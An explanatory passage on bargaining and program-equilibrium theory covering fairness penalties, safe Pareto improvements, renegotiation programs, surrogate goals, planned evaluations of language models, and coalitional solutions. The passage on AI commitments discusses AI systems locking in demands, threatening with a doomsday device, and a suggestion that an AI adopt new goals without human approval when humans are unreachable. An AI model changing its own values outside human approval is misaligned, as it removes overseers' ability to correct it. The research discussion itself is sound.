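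Armstrong agrees that players could use this power for blackmail, especially if they can negotiate. Since (5, 1.75) isn't efficient, both players would gain by moving their ideas of fairness closer together. But each can threaten to become less generous unless the other moves first. He notes that even tossing a coin to decide who picks the outcome is open to this, because a player can promise to pick a more generous outcome if they win the toss, in return for the same promise.

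### How large should the penalty be?

Yudkowsky's series of offers makes exaggeration costly. In his example, a player gives up two units for each unit it takes from the other, a penalty rate of 50%. Armstrong's solution has a rate of zero. To apply other rates to Row and Column, we can count a unit of Column's payoff as two of Row's, as in the imaginary currency used earlier. If both use a penalty rate of k, their offers meet where

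5 − x = 2k(2.5 − y) and 2(1.75 − y) = k(6.5 − x).

| Penalty rate | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.75 |
| 1% | 4.98 | 1.74 |
| 10% | 4.83 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 1 |

At a penalty rate of 50%, Column gains nothing over mutual defection, and at any higher rate it would prefer to defect. A 10% penalty reduces the players' payoffs only slightly, but it gives a player who only wants to maximise its own payoff a reason not to exaggerate. If Row claimed (7, 1.5) instead of (6.5, 1.75), its payoff would fall from 4.83 to 4.78, and Column's would fall by more, from 1.67 to 1.39.

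When two players honestly disagree about what is fair, both do better with lower penalties, and each gains from lowering its own penalty rate. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post concludes that two players who choose their rates optimally will end up almost exactly at Armstrong's solution. This assumes that neither player makes mistakes, enjoys the other's losses, or gives in to unfair demands.

That last assumption matters a lot. In a reply to comments, Yudkowsky imagines a population in which most players hold to the fair outcome but a few accept a worse one. With no penalty, even one such player gives everybody a reason to exaggerate, since they lose nothing by it against the others and might gain against that one. But exaggerators also meet each other. If Row claims (8, 1) and Column claims (2, 4), Armstrong's solution gives (2, 1) and the whole gain is lost.

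Random refusal has the same weakness if the acceptance probability is only just below the limit. Suppose 10% of Column players always accept (6.5, 1.75). The others must then accept it at most 63% of the time to stop Row from gaining by proposing it. If 25% always accept, the limit is about 56%, and if half do, it is 33⅓%. Once two thirds always accept, Row loses nothing by proposing it, even if the rest always refuse. So to set the right penalty, Column needs to know Row's payoffs and also estimate how many players in its position Row expects to always accept.

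### Sets of acceptable outcomes

In *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant (2017) turned Yudkowsky's principle into a formal procedure for any number of players. Garrabrant developed the series of posts with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon.

Each player chooses a probability for each of its actions, and the players randomise independently. An outcome lists all the players' probabilities. Each player has a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited, and this set may include outcomes in which it exploits others. The procedure keeps only the outcomes that are in every player's set, then picks one that is efficient among those.

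For this to work, the sets must have some outcome in common. Garrabrant therefore requires each set to come from a response rule fᵢ, which takes an outcome and returns the choices that player i would consider acceptable for itself. The set is then

Fᵢ = {r : rᵢ is in fᵢ(r)}.

The rule must always return at least one choice, so that a player can always avoid exploitation through its own actions. It must also include every mixture of the choices it returns and have a closed graph, a form of continuity that rules out certain sudden jumps in those choices as the other players change what they do. Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees an outcome at which every player's choice is acceptable to that player. The set of such outcomes also includes its limit points, so it contains an efficient outcome.

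In one of Garrabrant's examples, two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate with probabilities p and q. The first gets 2q − p and the second gets 2p − q, so cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If both always cooperate, each gets 1. But each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8.

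Each also applies a penalty of 10%, so that for every unit a player falls below 1.1, the other must fall at least a tenth of a unit below 0.8. If u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs, the first player accepts an outcome when

0.8 − u₂ ≥ 0.1(1.1 − u₁).

The second player's condition is the same with the payoffs swapped. The two sets overlap in a kite-shaped region. At the region's only efficient point, both players cooperate with probability 23/30 and each gets about 0.77, which is less than the 0.8 that Armstrong's solution would give but far more than the 0 from mutual defection.

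The common set doesn't always lead to a single outcome. In another example, the first player objects only to getting less than the other, while the second accepts any outcome in which it cooperates. Both players then accept every outcome in which the second cooperates, and all of these outcomes are efficient. A later post in the *Cooperative Oracles* series adds a bystander to the Prisoner's Dilemma. The bystander has no actions but wants the other two players to do badly. No outcome can then be better than another for all three, so even mutual defection passes the efficiency test.

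Row and Column's lotteries are correlated, so Garrabrant's proof doesn't cover them directly, but their programs can still compare sets of joint distributions. With a penalty rate of 10%, both players' sets include mutual defection, so the sets overlap. The efficient outcome in both sets is the one in the table, about (4.83, 1.67).

### Is a random refusal a threat?

Once Row has proposed (6.5, 1.75), Column gets 1.75 by accepting and 1 by refusing, so each refusal lowers Column's own payoff. Column still commits to refusing a third of the time because this affects what Row proposes. Random refusal is therefore a threat, and like other threats it can still make sense as a policy chosen in advance. The entry *Ultimatum game* notes that a proposer may consider the responder's policy when deciding what to offer.

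Random refusal is milder than Row's harm action, because it leaves Row with 2, which Row could have got anyway. But one of Yudkowsky's readers calls it "pure blackmail" to choose Yudkowsky's penalty over Armstrong's solution. The reader still thinks giving in to this kind of blackmail is reasonable, because a player who can't profit from an unfair claim loses nothing by dropping it.

Column's policy works best if Row chooses its proposal in response to it. Row may instead submit a program that names (6.5, 1.75) regardless of what Column does. Samin thinks Column should apply the same policy to this program, because treating rigid players more gently would encourage people to become rigid or to send representatives with no authority to compromise. A reader asks whether Column should also refuse to swerve for a boulder rolling down a hill. Samin replies that it should swerve, because a natural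 boulder isn't there to influence anybody's choices. So Column sometimes needs to know why Row's program is rigid, and the code may not show this.

DiGiovanni (2023) makes a more basic objection in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. It concerns powerful AI systems that bargain with each other, but it applies to Row and Column too. Refusing unfair demands solves the problem if nearly everyone does it with the same idea of fairness, or if the other side adapts to the policy. Column, however, has chosen a policy that doesn't adapt to Row's, to keep Row from exploiting it. Row can reason the same way and make a fixed demand to try to get Column to adapt.

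Because of the same symmetry, a player who refuses at random can still exaggerate its fair share. If Row simply adapted to Column's policy, Column could claim that (2.5, 3.75) was fair, and Row would propose it because demanding more would get Row less than 2.5. Row is protected from this only if it is also willing to refuse.

A player might also reject the whole procedure. Suppose Row expects Column to give in completely if the only alternative is mutual defection. The procedure makes disagreement less harmful, so Column may demand more if Row agrees to it. Row therefore has a reason to refuse. Column could promise to demand no more than it would have without the procedure. But DiGiovanni notes that such a promise is hard to verify, because it concerns what Column would have done in a situation that never arose.

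### Where the fair outcome comes from

Yudkowsky assumes that each player already has a "magical" definition of a fair outcome. He hoped a good way of using such a definition might suggest what it should be. Random refusal by itself protects any idea of fairness equally well. For example, if Column considered the egalitarian deal of (4, 3) fair, it would accept (6.5, 1.75) less than 4/9 of the time. Row would then expect just under 4 and Column about 1.33. Diffractor likewise assumes a fair target when using this construction against players who hold out for more than their ROSE share.

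The disagreement point also matters, because Column has to know what Row gets after a refusal. If Row could get 4 elsewhere and Column accepted two thirds of the time, Row would expect about 5.67 and would gain by asking for too much. Column would have to lower its acceptance probability to just under 40% to prevent this. If Row's program instead actually harms Column after a refusal, making the disagreement point (1, −1), Column can accept up to 8/11 of the time but expects only about 1 instead of 1.5. Row expects about 5 either way, so it can make refusals worse for Column while losing almost nothing itself.

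Economists have studied a related problem called meta-bargaining, in which each player chooses a bargaining rule and a mechanism turns the two choices into an outcome. Van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, proposed a mechanism that favours the Nash rule. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) found that this mechanism's outcomes aren't always efficient and proposed a modified version that leads to the same conclusions. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, also supports the Nash rule, using a game in which players can choose any bargaining rule.

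However, the result can depend on the mechanism. In *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014), players can either revise their claims or make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. The outcome is the Nash solution if players can't revise their claims, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if they can make every revision. Players who prefer different rules therefore have a reason to argue about the mechanism too.

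Even a mechanism that led both players to the Nash rule wouldn't settle Row and Column's dispute, which is about the disagreement point.

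## What can each player secure without agreeing on fairness?

Row and Column can make their disagreements less harmful without agreeing on what is fair. Suppose Row's program takes its harm action whenever the two programs name different lotteries, which gives payoffs of (1, −1). Both players would prefer to fall back on mutual defection, which gives (2, 1). But Row will want to keep its threat if Column would respond to a milder fallback by demanding more. The players therefore need a change that makes conflict less harmful without changing their demands.

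### Replacing the conflict and keeping the demands

Oesterheld and Conitzer call a change of this kind a safe Pareto improvement. In their setting, each player hands the game to a representative, and the players can jointly tell the representatives which actions to consider and how to value the results. Write Γ for the original game, Γ′ for the game in the new instructions, and Π(Γ) for the outcome the representatives reach when they play Γ. The instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if, for every player i,

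uᵢ(Π(Γ′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

The inequality must hold even if the players cannot assign probabilities to how their representatives would play.

In the example of two countries that want the same desert, each country can also send its leader without troops to claim it. This is normally a mistake, because a country that has troops would invade. But both countries can order their representatives to leave the troops at home and to consider a clash between the two leaders as bad as a war.

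| Who claims the desert | Payoffs with troops | Payoffs the representatives are told to use | Payoffs the countries really get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only one | 2 for the claimant, 0 for the other | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives see the same numbers as before, so Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that they make the same choices. They also assume that representatives never use strictly dominated actions, so leaders without troops play no part in the original game. If each country would have claimed the desert with probability 1/4, each now expects 1 instead of 0.75. If they would have played differently, the gain may be larger or smaller, but neither country can end up worse off. Each order applies only if the other country gives the matching one, because otherwise a country could send troops against an unarmed leader.

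An ordinary agreement can fail in such games because the players disagree about what would happen without it. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with Chicken. Suppose a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if they crash, each gets −9. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives each driver 3 on average. But if each expects the other to swerve without a coin toss, each expects to get 5 and refuses the toss. Even a driver who doesn't expect the other to swerve has a reason to claim to expect it.

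Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by having the drivers write down "straight" or "swerve" while contracts determine what happens. If both write "straight", they both swerve and get 3 each, but each then pays 12 to an outside investor. That leaves them with −9 each, as in a crash. The drivers sell the investor the right to these payments in advance. An investor who thinks each driver writes "straight" one time in six values the right at 24/36, or two thirds of a unit. The drivers split the price and keep it whatever they write, so their incentives don't change. The investor is gambling on what the drivers write, and must have no way to influence them.

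### Players may want different improvements

Suppose two countries are about to fight a ruinous war over a territory, and one of them has a 70% chance of winning. They could instead hold a lottery that gives that country the territory 70% of the time, or toss a fair coin. Both countries may prefer either method to war but disagree about which to use. If each accepts only its favourite, they go to war. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* uses a similar case to explain what Oesterheld and Conitzer call the selection problem.

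Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied this problem in randomly generated two-player games, with 50,000 games for each size from three to nine actions per player. Safe improvements were much more common, and much larger, when the players could combine written-down choices with payments to each other. But payments tended to make it harder to settle on one improvement, because the players could use them to shift gains between themselves. The choice tended to be easier when the players changed what their representatives want, as the two countries did.

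A safe improvement on the usual instructions may still be worse for a player than some third option. For example, a country might do best by ordering its representative to send troops no matter what. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni suggests addressing this problem by finding a change that helps the players whatever strategies they started with.

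### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues construct such a change for program games. Dana and Eli are the two people whose software assistants failed to agree on a meeting. The payoffs, with Dana's first, are (3, 1) for Dana's favourite slot, (1, 3) for Eli's, (1, 1) for a third slot, and (0, 0) for a missed meeting. Dana and Eli had mistaken beliefs about each other, so each submitted a program that accepts only its owner's favourite slot.

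A renegotiation program adds a second stage:

1. It contains a default program, which is whatever its owner would otherwise have submitted.
2. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default against that program.
3. If the other program does renegotiate, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
4. It applies a rule that replaces bad outcomes with ones at least as good for both players. The rule might replace a missed meeting with the third slot.
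5. If both programs' rules give the same replacement, it plays its part in that outcome. Otherwise it does what its default would have done.

If Dana's and Eli's rules both replace a missed meeting with the third slot, their rigid defaults lead to (1, 1). The replacement never makes either of them worse off, so adding the same rule to both programs is a safe Pareto improvement for any pair of defaults.

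DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that Dana can add renegotiation to any default program without lowering her expected payoff, provided she is certain that, when the programs don't end up renegotiating, Eli's program responds to hers exactly as it would have responded to the default. She then gets the same payoff as with the default if they don't renegotiate, and at least as much if they do.

### Accepting a range of outcomes

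These programs still need matching rules. If Dana's rule replaces a missed meeting with her favourite slot and Eli's rule replaces it with his own favourite, they miss each other again. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of outcomes it would accept instead of the default. If the two sets overlap, a shared selection rule picks an outcome that is efficient within the overlap. If they don't, the defaults stand.

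Suppose the programs can also use lotteries, so that payoffs between those of the slots are possible. Dana can accept (3, 1) and every outcome no better than it for either player. If Eli's program also accepts (3, 1), and the selection rule picks it, she gets her best outcome. If Eli's program accepts only (1, 3) and outcomes no better than that for either player, the outcomes both programs accept give each player at most 1, and they end up at (1, 1). Dana therefore gains something even against a stubborn opponent, and she keeps her chance of getting 3 against a generous one.

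The players don't need to fight over the selection rule if each expects the other to bargain equally hard under every rule. If a rule favours Dana, Eli can remove from his set the outcomes he doesn't want it to pick. The players can reproduce any result under any rule by narrowing their sets to that single outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare choosing the rule to choosing a programming language, where both players have to make the same choice but have no reason to prefer a particular one.

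Each program must also be able to adjust its set to the other program. Suppose the outcome would be (0.9, 0.8) if Dana faced a stubborn version of Eli's program and (2, 0.8) if she faced a softer one. If she also accepts (1, 1) from both, she gains 0.1 against the stubborn version, but the selection rule might pick (1, 1) over (2, 0.8) against the softer one, and she would lose 1. She should therefore accept (1, 1) only from the stubborn version.

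### The lowest efficient payoff

The efficient outcomes run from (3, 1) to (1, 3), so each player gets at least 1 in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this pair of lowest payoffs, (1, 1), the Pareto meet minimum, a name they take from the economist Matthew Rabin. The third slot also gives (1, 1).

To secure it, each player adds certain outcomes to the set it accepts. Suppose the programs would otherwise reach payoffs of d for Dana and e for Eli. Dana adds every outcome in which

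Eli gets exactly max(e, 1) and Dana gets at least max(d, 1).

After a missed meeting, d and e are both 0, so Dana adds everything from (1, 1) to (3, 1), and Eli adds everything from (1, 1) to (1, 3). The two additions overlap only at (1, 1), so the programs choose the third slot instead of missing the meeting.

Dana adds no outcome that gives Eli more than 1, because 1 is what he would get by giving in to her completely. If she also accepted (2, 2), Eli could remove (3, 1) from his own set to secure (2, 2), and Dana would lose a unit. None of the outcomes she does add is better for Eli and worse for her than what they would otherwise have got, so he has no such reason to remove outcomes from his set.

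The proof that these additions are safe depends on several conditions:

- The players choose their programs independently, can read each other's code exactly, and know each other's payoffs.
- Each is certain that a program that never renegotiates treats theirs as it would treat their default.
- Each is certain that the other's program will respond to the added outcomes, if at all, only by accepting some of them too.
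- If new outcomes are at least as good for both players as the one the selection rule would have picked, its new choice is also at least as good for both.

Under these conditions, neither player can lower its expected payoff by adding the outcomes, and if both add them, each gets at least 1. The players don't have to know each other's programs in advance or agree on a fair split. But the proof doesn't show that a player gains by adding the outcomes, so DiGiovanni and colleagues also have to assume that an indifferent player chooses the larger set.

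### Why the guarantee goes no higher

Dana and Eli can end up at (1, 1) even though it is inefficient. Suppose Dana thinks Eli will almost certainly let her have (3, 1). Accepting anything better for Eli then risks lowering her own payoff for no gain, so she offers him no more than 1. If Eli believes the same about Dana, both offer the minimum and get 1.

Forcing them to keep negotiating doesn't solve this. Suppose they have ten rounds and must make some improvement in each. Dana thinks Eli will most likely settle for 1.01 in the last round, which would leave her with 2.99, so she plans to raise her offer to him by only 0.001 per round. If Eli has the same plan, they improve in every round and finish at (1.01, 1.01). DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, however many rounds there are and however small the margin chosen, some beliefs that meet their conditions leave the players within that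 margin of the minimum. So a higher guarantee would require stronger assumptions about the players' beliefs.

Rabin found the same minimum in a model where players talk before they act. If each player knows the other's strategy, apart from any randomising, both get at least their lowest efficient payoff. They have no such guarantee if each knows only that the other is acting rationally on beliefs that may be mistaken. Programs restore the guarantee for players with mistaken beliefs, because each program can adjust to the other's code after the players submit their programs. Yudkowsky's series of worsening offers also secures this minimum if everyone uses it, but *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that he did not prove that each player would choose to use it.

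### What the guarantee is worth to Row and Column

For Row and Column, the efficient line runs from (10, 0) to (0, 5), so each player's lowest payoff on it is 0. Both do better under mutual defection, which pays (2, 1). Counting only the deals that neither player would refuse, from (2, 4) to (8, 1), raises the minimum payoffs to the same (2, 1), so the guarantee adds nothing when the programs fall back on mutual defection.

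It helps a little if Row's program falls back on harm, at (1, −1). Column is then sure of at least 0, and Row keeps at least 1. Replacing harm with mutual defection would do more for both, but Row might refuse. Column would then get 1 if negotiation failed, so it would have reason to reject Row's largest possible demand, (10, 0), which gives it 0.

The guarantee helps most when fighting is far worse than giving in. If a crash in Chicken gives each driver −100 and a driver who swerves alone gets −1, the guarantee replaces the crash with an outcome that gives each driver at least −1.

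The players must also not treat a milder fallback as the new disagreement point. When Row can harm Column, the Nash rule gives (6.5, 1.75) from (1, −1). The same rule would give (5.5, 2.25) from (1, 0), the milder fallback, so Row would lose one unit by agreeing to soften the conflict. Row can safely agree only if both players keep bargaining as if the harm would still happen. The milder fallback then doesn't change either player's bargaining power, including any that comes from threats, so Row still gets 6.5 and Column can still object that this is unfair.

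### Bargaining harder because failure is cheaper

Keeping demands the same may be difficult in practice. If Eli knows that Dana will fall back on (1, 1) with any program that renegotiates, he loses nothing by insisting on his favourite slot. He gets 3 if she gives in and 1 if she doesn't, and giving in himself would also get him only 1. Dana can reason the same way. Both may then demand more than they would if a missed meeting still gave them nothing, which makes a deal at (2, 2) less likely.

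DiGiovanni acknowledges in the 2026 agenda that the program described above invites exploitation by offering its fallback to every program of the same type. He thinks making the offer conditional would fix this, but the formal argument still needs checking.

One possible condition, which he calls participation independence, is that a player must make the same demands as if the other player had not taken part in the improvement. Dana would offer the fallback only if Eli's program demands no more from her than it would have if she had used her default. She can verify this if she can read all of the program's code, but perhaps not otherwise.

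Even this condition may be too weak. Suppose Eli demands 60% whether or not Dana takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if he had known in advance that she wouldn't. He satisfies participation independence, but he still demands more because a failure to agree might do less harm. If Dana then doesn't take part, the two are more likely to end up in a real conflict. DiGiovanni describes a stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, that rules this out, but leaves open whether players need it.

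He also questions the belief that nobody will punish a player for renegotiating. Eli's program might check only whether Dana's renegotiates, perhaps because using more information would make Eli easier to exploit. If Eli's program then bargains harder against every program that renegotiates, Dana is better off with her default.

A surrogate goal might avoid some of these checks. One agent gives its successor a new goal and makes the successor care about it slightly more than the original one. Anyone who wants to threaten the successor then does better to threaten the new goal. If the threat fails and the threatener carries it out, nothing the first agent cared about is lost. The successor should give in exactly as often as before, so the threatener has no reason to object. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea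 in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. Other players might only have to verify the new goal, not how the agent would have behaved without it. But the agent may have to adopt the goal before it makes any other commitments. If it sets its demands first, it can make reckless ones, knowing that any retaliation will fall on something it doesn't value.

### Demands that nobody can take back

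All of this assumes that the players leave room for renegotiation when they commit. In an example from DiGiovanni, two AI systems want the same resource, and each can bind a successor to demand 60% of it. Because each system needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before either learns of the other's, and then neither successor can accept less.

Each system could promise to drop its demand if it turns out to conflict with the other's, but that would encourage the other to demand more, just as flexible programs encouraged rigid ones in the meeting example.

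Renegotiation programs don't require either side to lower its demand. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, one system demands half of the influence over a successor's values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Both can keep these demands and add a clause under which, if the demands clash, each tries to seize control without using the device. The outcome is still a conflict, but a less destructive one. Both commitments must include the clause from the start or leave the systems free to add it later.

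People could also remove the option by accident. Developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against other dangers. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests letting the system adopt surrogate goals without approval when it cannot reach any humans.

### Tests of language models

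The Center on Long-Term Risk published DiGiovanni's agenda in April 2026. At a workshop that February, outside researchers had urged the Center to clarify the concepts further and to look for model behaviour that is unambiguously bad. The agenda proposes testing whether language models recommend commitments that rule out safe improvements, or fail to suggest an improvement where one would clearly help. It also proposes testing whether models misunderstand the definition or are overconfident about questions that experts still dispute. The researchers plan to start with ordinary conversations, then move to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents, and then to more realistic simulations.

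DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he is unsure how much we can learn about future models from current ones. Training a model to avoid these failures could also change its other behaviour in harmful ways, so he wants to target narrow mistakes instead of its general style of bargaining.

The work is at an early stage. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) suggests a workflow and some next steps for other researchers, and gives a rough account of which behaviour should count as a failure. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes the organisation's published evaluation work as a brief report on initial efforts. The organisation was still building a benchmark of how well models understand and reason about safe improvements, and said that a shortage of researchers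 was holding back progress.

The agenda includes an informal observation that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe improvements, even when given a lot of background material. This is a reason not to rely on them to discover renegotiation on their own, but it doesn't show how often they would lock in incompatible demands in a real negotiation. The case for renegotiation programs still rests on proofs about players who can read each other's code perfectly and hold the required beliefs.

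## What changes with three or more players?

Two players can only agree or fail to agree, but when there are three, any two can also combine against the third or leave and make their own deal. This affects which outcomes programs can enforce and which divisions the players will accept.

### How hard two players can punish a third

A player's minimax value depends on how well its punishers can coordinate. Suppose a merchant carries goods worth 4 along one of two roads. Two bandits can rob the merchant only if both wait on the road the merchant takes. If each bandit tosses a separate coin to choose a road, they are both on the right road a quarter of the time, so the merchant keeps 3 on average. The bandits can't do better by choosing independently. If they share one coin toss, they always wait together and catch the merchant half the time, so the merchant keeps 2 on average.

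A plan that gives the merchant 2.5 is therefore stable only if the bandits can correlate their actions using a random draw that the merchant can't see. If the draw is public, the merchant's program can read it too and take the other road.

Definitions of the minimax value differ on whether punishers can correlate their actions. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) lets them, so a computer can find the harshest punishment by linear programming. Cooper and colleagues, whose programs can all read the same random sequence, assume that punishers randomise independently. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017) studies repeated contests between a team and a single opponent in which the team members have only private randomness.

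Programs also have to work out whom to punish. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's and finds that it defects. Player 2 may be cheating, or may be punishing player 3 for cheating in an earlier simulated round. If each program simulated both others, every simulation could start two more, and the process might never end.

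Cooper and colleagues' programs avoid both problems by working out which round they are in before they simulate anything, so player 1 can see who defected first. A defector gains 5, but if the others detect the defection, it loses 3 from player 1's punishment and another 3 because the third player stops cooperating. They detect it with probability 1 − ε, so defecting has no expected net gain if ε is at most 1/6.

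Without shared randomness, punishers may fail to act at the same time. Cooper and colleagues describe three pirates who get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. The first pirate can grab 14 instead, but if the other two both hire lawyers, everyone gets 9. Suppose the first pirate grabs with probability 3/4. The other two can each independently detect this at most three quarters of the time, so both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. The first pirate then averages 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others punish by grabbing gold themselves, the first pirate still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues' programs can therefore sustain full cooperation in this game only with shared randomness.

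### When two players can leave together

Suppose three players can pay each other. Together they can earn 15. Players 1 and 2 can earn 12 without player 3, and players 1 and 3 can earn 6 without player 2. Players 2 and 3 earn nothing without player 1, and nobody earns anything alone.

Each player's disagreement payoff is 0, so the Nash rule gives everyone 5. This is a program equilibrium, because a player who alone switches to a different program gets nothing. But players 1 and 2 receive only 10 between them, and they could share 12 if they both submitted programs that leave out player 3.

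The Shapley value takes such groups into account. If the players join one at a time, each arrival adds some amount to the group's earnings. The Shapley value gives each player the average of the amount it adds, taken over all possible joining orders.

| Order of joining | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
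| 2, 3, 1 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 8 | 5 | 2 |

No group gains by leaving this deal. Together, players 1 and 2 get 13, players 1 and 3 get 10, and players 2 and 3 get 7.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that four conditions lead to this rule. It divides the whole total, treats interchangeable players alike, gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, and values a player's part in two unrelated games at the sum of that player's values in each. *Bargaining and value* (1996) justifies the rule differently, with a model of bargaining among any number of players. The model leads to the Shapley value when players can pay each other, and to the Nash rule in pure bargaining problems, where no group smaller than the whole can achieve anything.

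Some groups may still do better by leaving. If three players can earn 15 together and any pair can earn 12 on its own, the Shapley value gives each player 5, so any two players would get 10 by staying and 12 by leaving. No other division of the 15 would keep every pair from leaving. Each pair would need at least 12 to stay, which makes 36 for the three pairs, but each player belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' payoffs add up to only 30.

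### What the others do after a group leaves

In the example, players 1 and 2 earn 12 whatever player 3 does, but often a group's earnings depend on how the others respond when it leaves. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, give two examples in which this response determines whether an agreement can last. In the first, three countries decide how much to reduce pollution. All benefit equally from the total reduction, but each pays for its own. In the second, three firms form a cartel to keep prices high. The table shows the payoffs when the three countries or firms are identical, with the cartel's profits in convenient units.

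| | Pollution | Cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Each one's share if all three agree | 3.46 | 12 |
| Leaver's payoff if the other two stay together | 3.50 | 16 |
| Leaver's payoff if the other two also separate | 2.67 | 9 |
| Payoff to each of the other two if they stay together | 2.89 | 8 |

If one country leaves, the other two still do better by cooperating with each other, since they get 2.89 instead of 2.67. The leaver can count on benefiting from their efforts, so it leaves. Payments can't prevent this, because each of the three countries would need about 3.50 to stay, which adds up to more than they have to share. If a firm leaves the cartel, by contrast, the other two do better by separating. The leaver would then get 9 instead of the 12 it gets in the cartel, so it stays.

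Both predictions assume that after a player leaves, the groups play an equilibrium against each other. Each group coordinates its own members and does what is best for them, given what the other groups do. No country pollutes more, and no firm cuts its prices, just to punish the player that left.

### Measuring a group by its fight with everyone else

Harsanyi's many-player solution instead assumes that everyone outside a group joins forces against it. Kohlberg and Neyman define the threat power of a group S as

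δ(S) = max min (total payoff of S − total payoff of everyone else),

where S chooses its joint actions to maximise the difference and everyone else chooses theirs to minimise it. For the group of all players, δ is simply the largest total. As with the Shapley value, the players then join in random order. A player's value is the average of δ over the groups that exist just after it joins. With two players, this gives the CoCo value.

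In the example, players 1 and 2 can earn 12 while player 3 earns nothing, so their threat power is 12 and player 3's is −12. If the groups can't affect each other's earnings, the values are 8, 5 and 2 again. But if player 3 can spend 2 to destroy 6 of the 12 that players 1 and 2 earn without it, it would do so in a contest with them, because that shrinks the difference between their earnings and its own from 12 to 8.

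| How a group's worth is measured | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium after a departure | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Most the group can guarantee itself | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Contest with everyone else | 7⅓ | 4⅓ | 3⅓ |

The second row uses the method of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which Shapley adopted. It calculates separately how much each group can guarantee itself, so it counts the damage to players 1 and 2 but not what player 3 would lose by causing it, whereas Harsanyi's method counts both.

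The first row assumes that player 3 wouldn't give up 2 to hurt players who had already left. If players 1 and 2 believe this, they will reject Harsanyi's deal, which gives them 11⅔ together, and leave to get 12. Player 3 could deter them from leaving by submitting a program that carries out the sabotage automatically. So the disagreement about rewarding threats remains with more than two players, and it also affects whether the group stays together.

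Competition between players can matter as much as threats. In one of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, an official decides which building projects to approve and gets nothing directly from any of them. Nine people each have an equally profitable project. If the official can approve all nine, the official's value is half the total profit. If the official can approve only one, the value is 90% of that project's profit, because the applicants can replace each other. In another case, two regulators must approve or reject a large number of projects as a group. If both must approve, together they get about 42% of the profit. If either one's approval is enough, together they get about 8%.

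The official who approves one of nine projects never has a higher direct payoff than an applicant, but has a much higher value. This is reasonable because every project needs the official, and no particular applicant is essential. The official's higher value violates payoff dominance, one of the conditions that Kalai and Kalai used to derive the two-player CoCo value. Kohlberg and Neyman reject that condition for larger games. They use Shapley's four conditions, applied to the game itself, and add a fifth, balanced threats, which sets everyone's value to zero if no group has any threat power.

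If the players can't pay each other, Harsanyi's solution uses the imaginary currency described earlier. The same exchange rates must apply to the final agreement and to every contest between a group and everyone else. Harsanyi also showed that a group can let any member choose its threat, because even a member who cares only about their own share of the final agreement will choose the threat that is best for the group in the contest.

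In general games where players can't pay each other, the model in *Bargaining and value* leads to the consistent value of Maschler and Owen, not to this extension. So people who accept the Shapley value when payments are possible may still disagree about what should replace it when they aren't.

### Letting group threats limit the deal

Vohra and Ray treat a group's threat in the way that the outside-option principle treats one player's threat to leave. A group can block any deal that gives every member less than it would get by leaving together. Among the deals that no group blocks, their rule chooses the one that maximises

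(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂)(x₃ − d₃),

where x is each player's payoff and d is its individual disagreement payoff. The rule subtracts only the individual disagreement payoffs, so a group's threat matters only if it would otherwise block the deal.

A group that leaves must also divide its earnings by this rule. In the example, players 1 and 2 would split their 12 equally, so giving one of them 6 is enough to stop them leaving together. The rule therefore gives either (6, 4.5, 4.5) or (4.5, 6, 4.5). Players 1 and 2 get a total of 10.5 in both cases, so they could both gain by leaving and dividing the 12 unequally, for example into 6.75 and 5.25, but Vohra and Ray don't consider that threat credible. An earlier solution by Compte and Jehiel lets groups threaten any division and gives (6, 6, 3).

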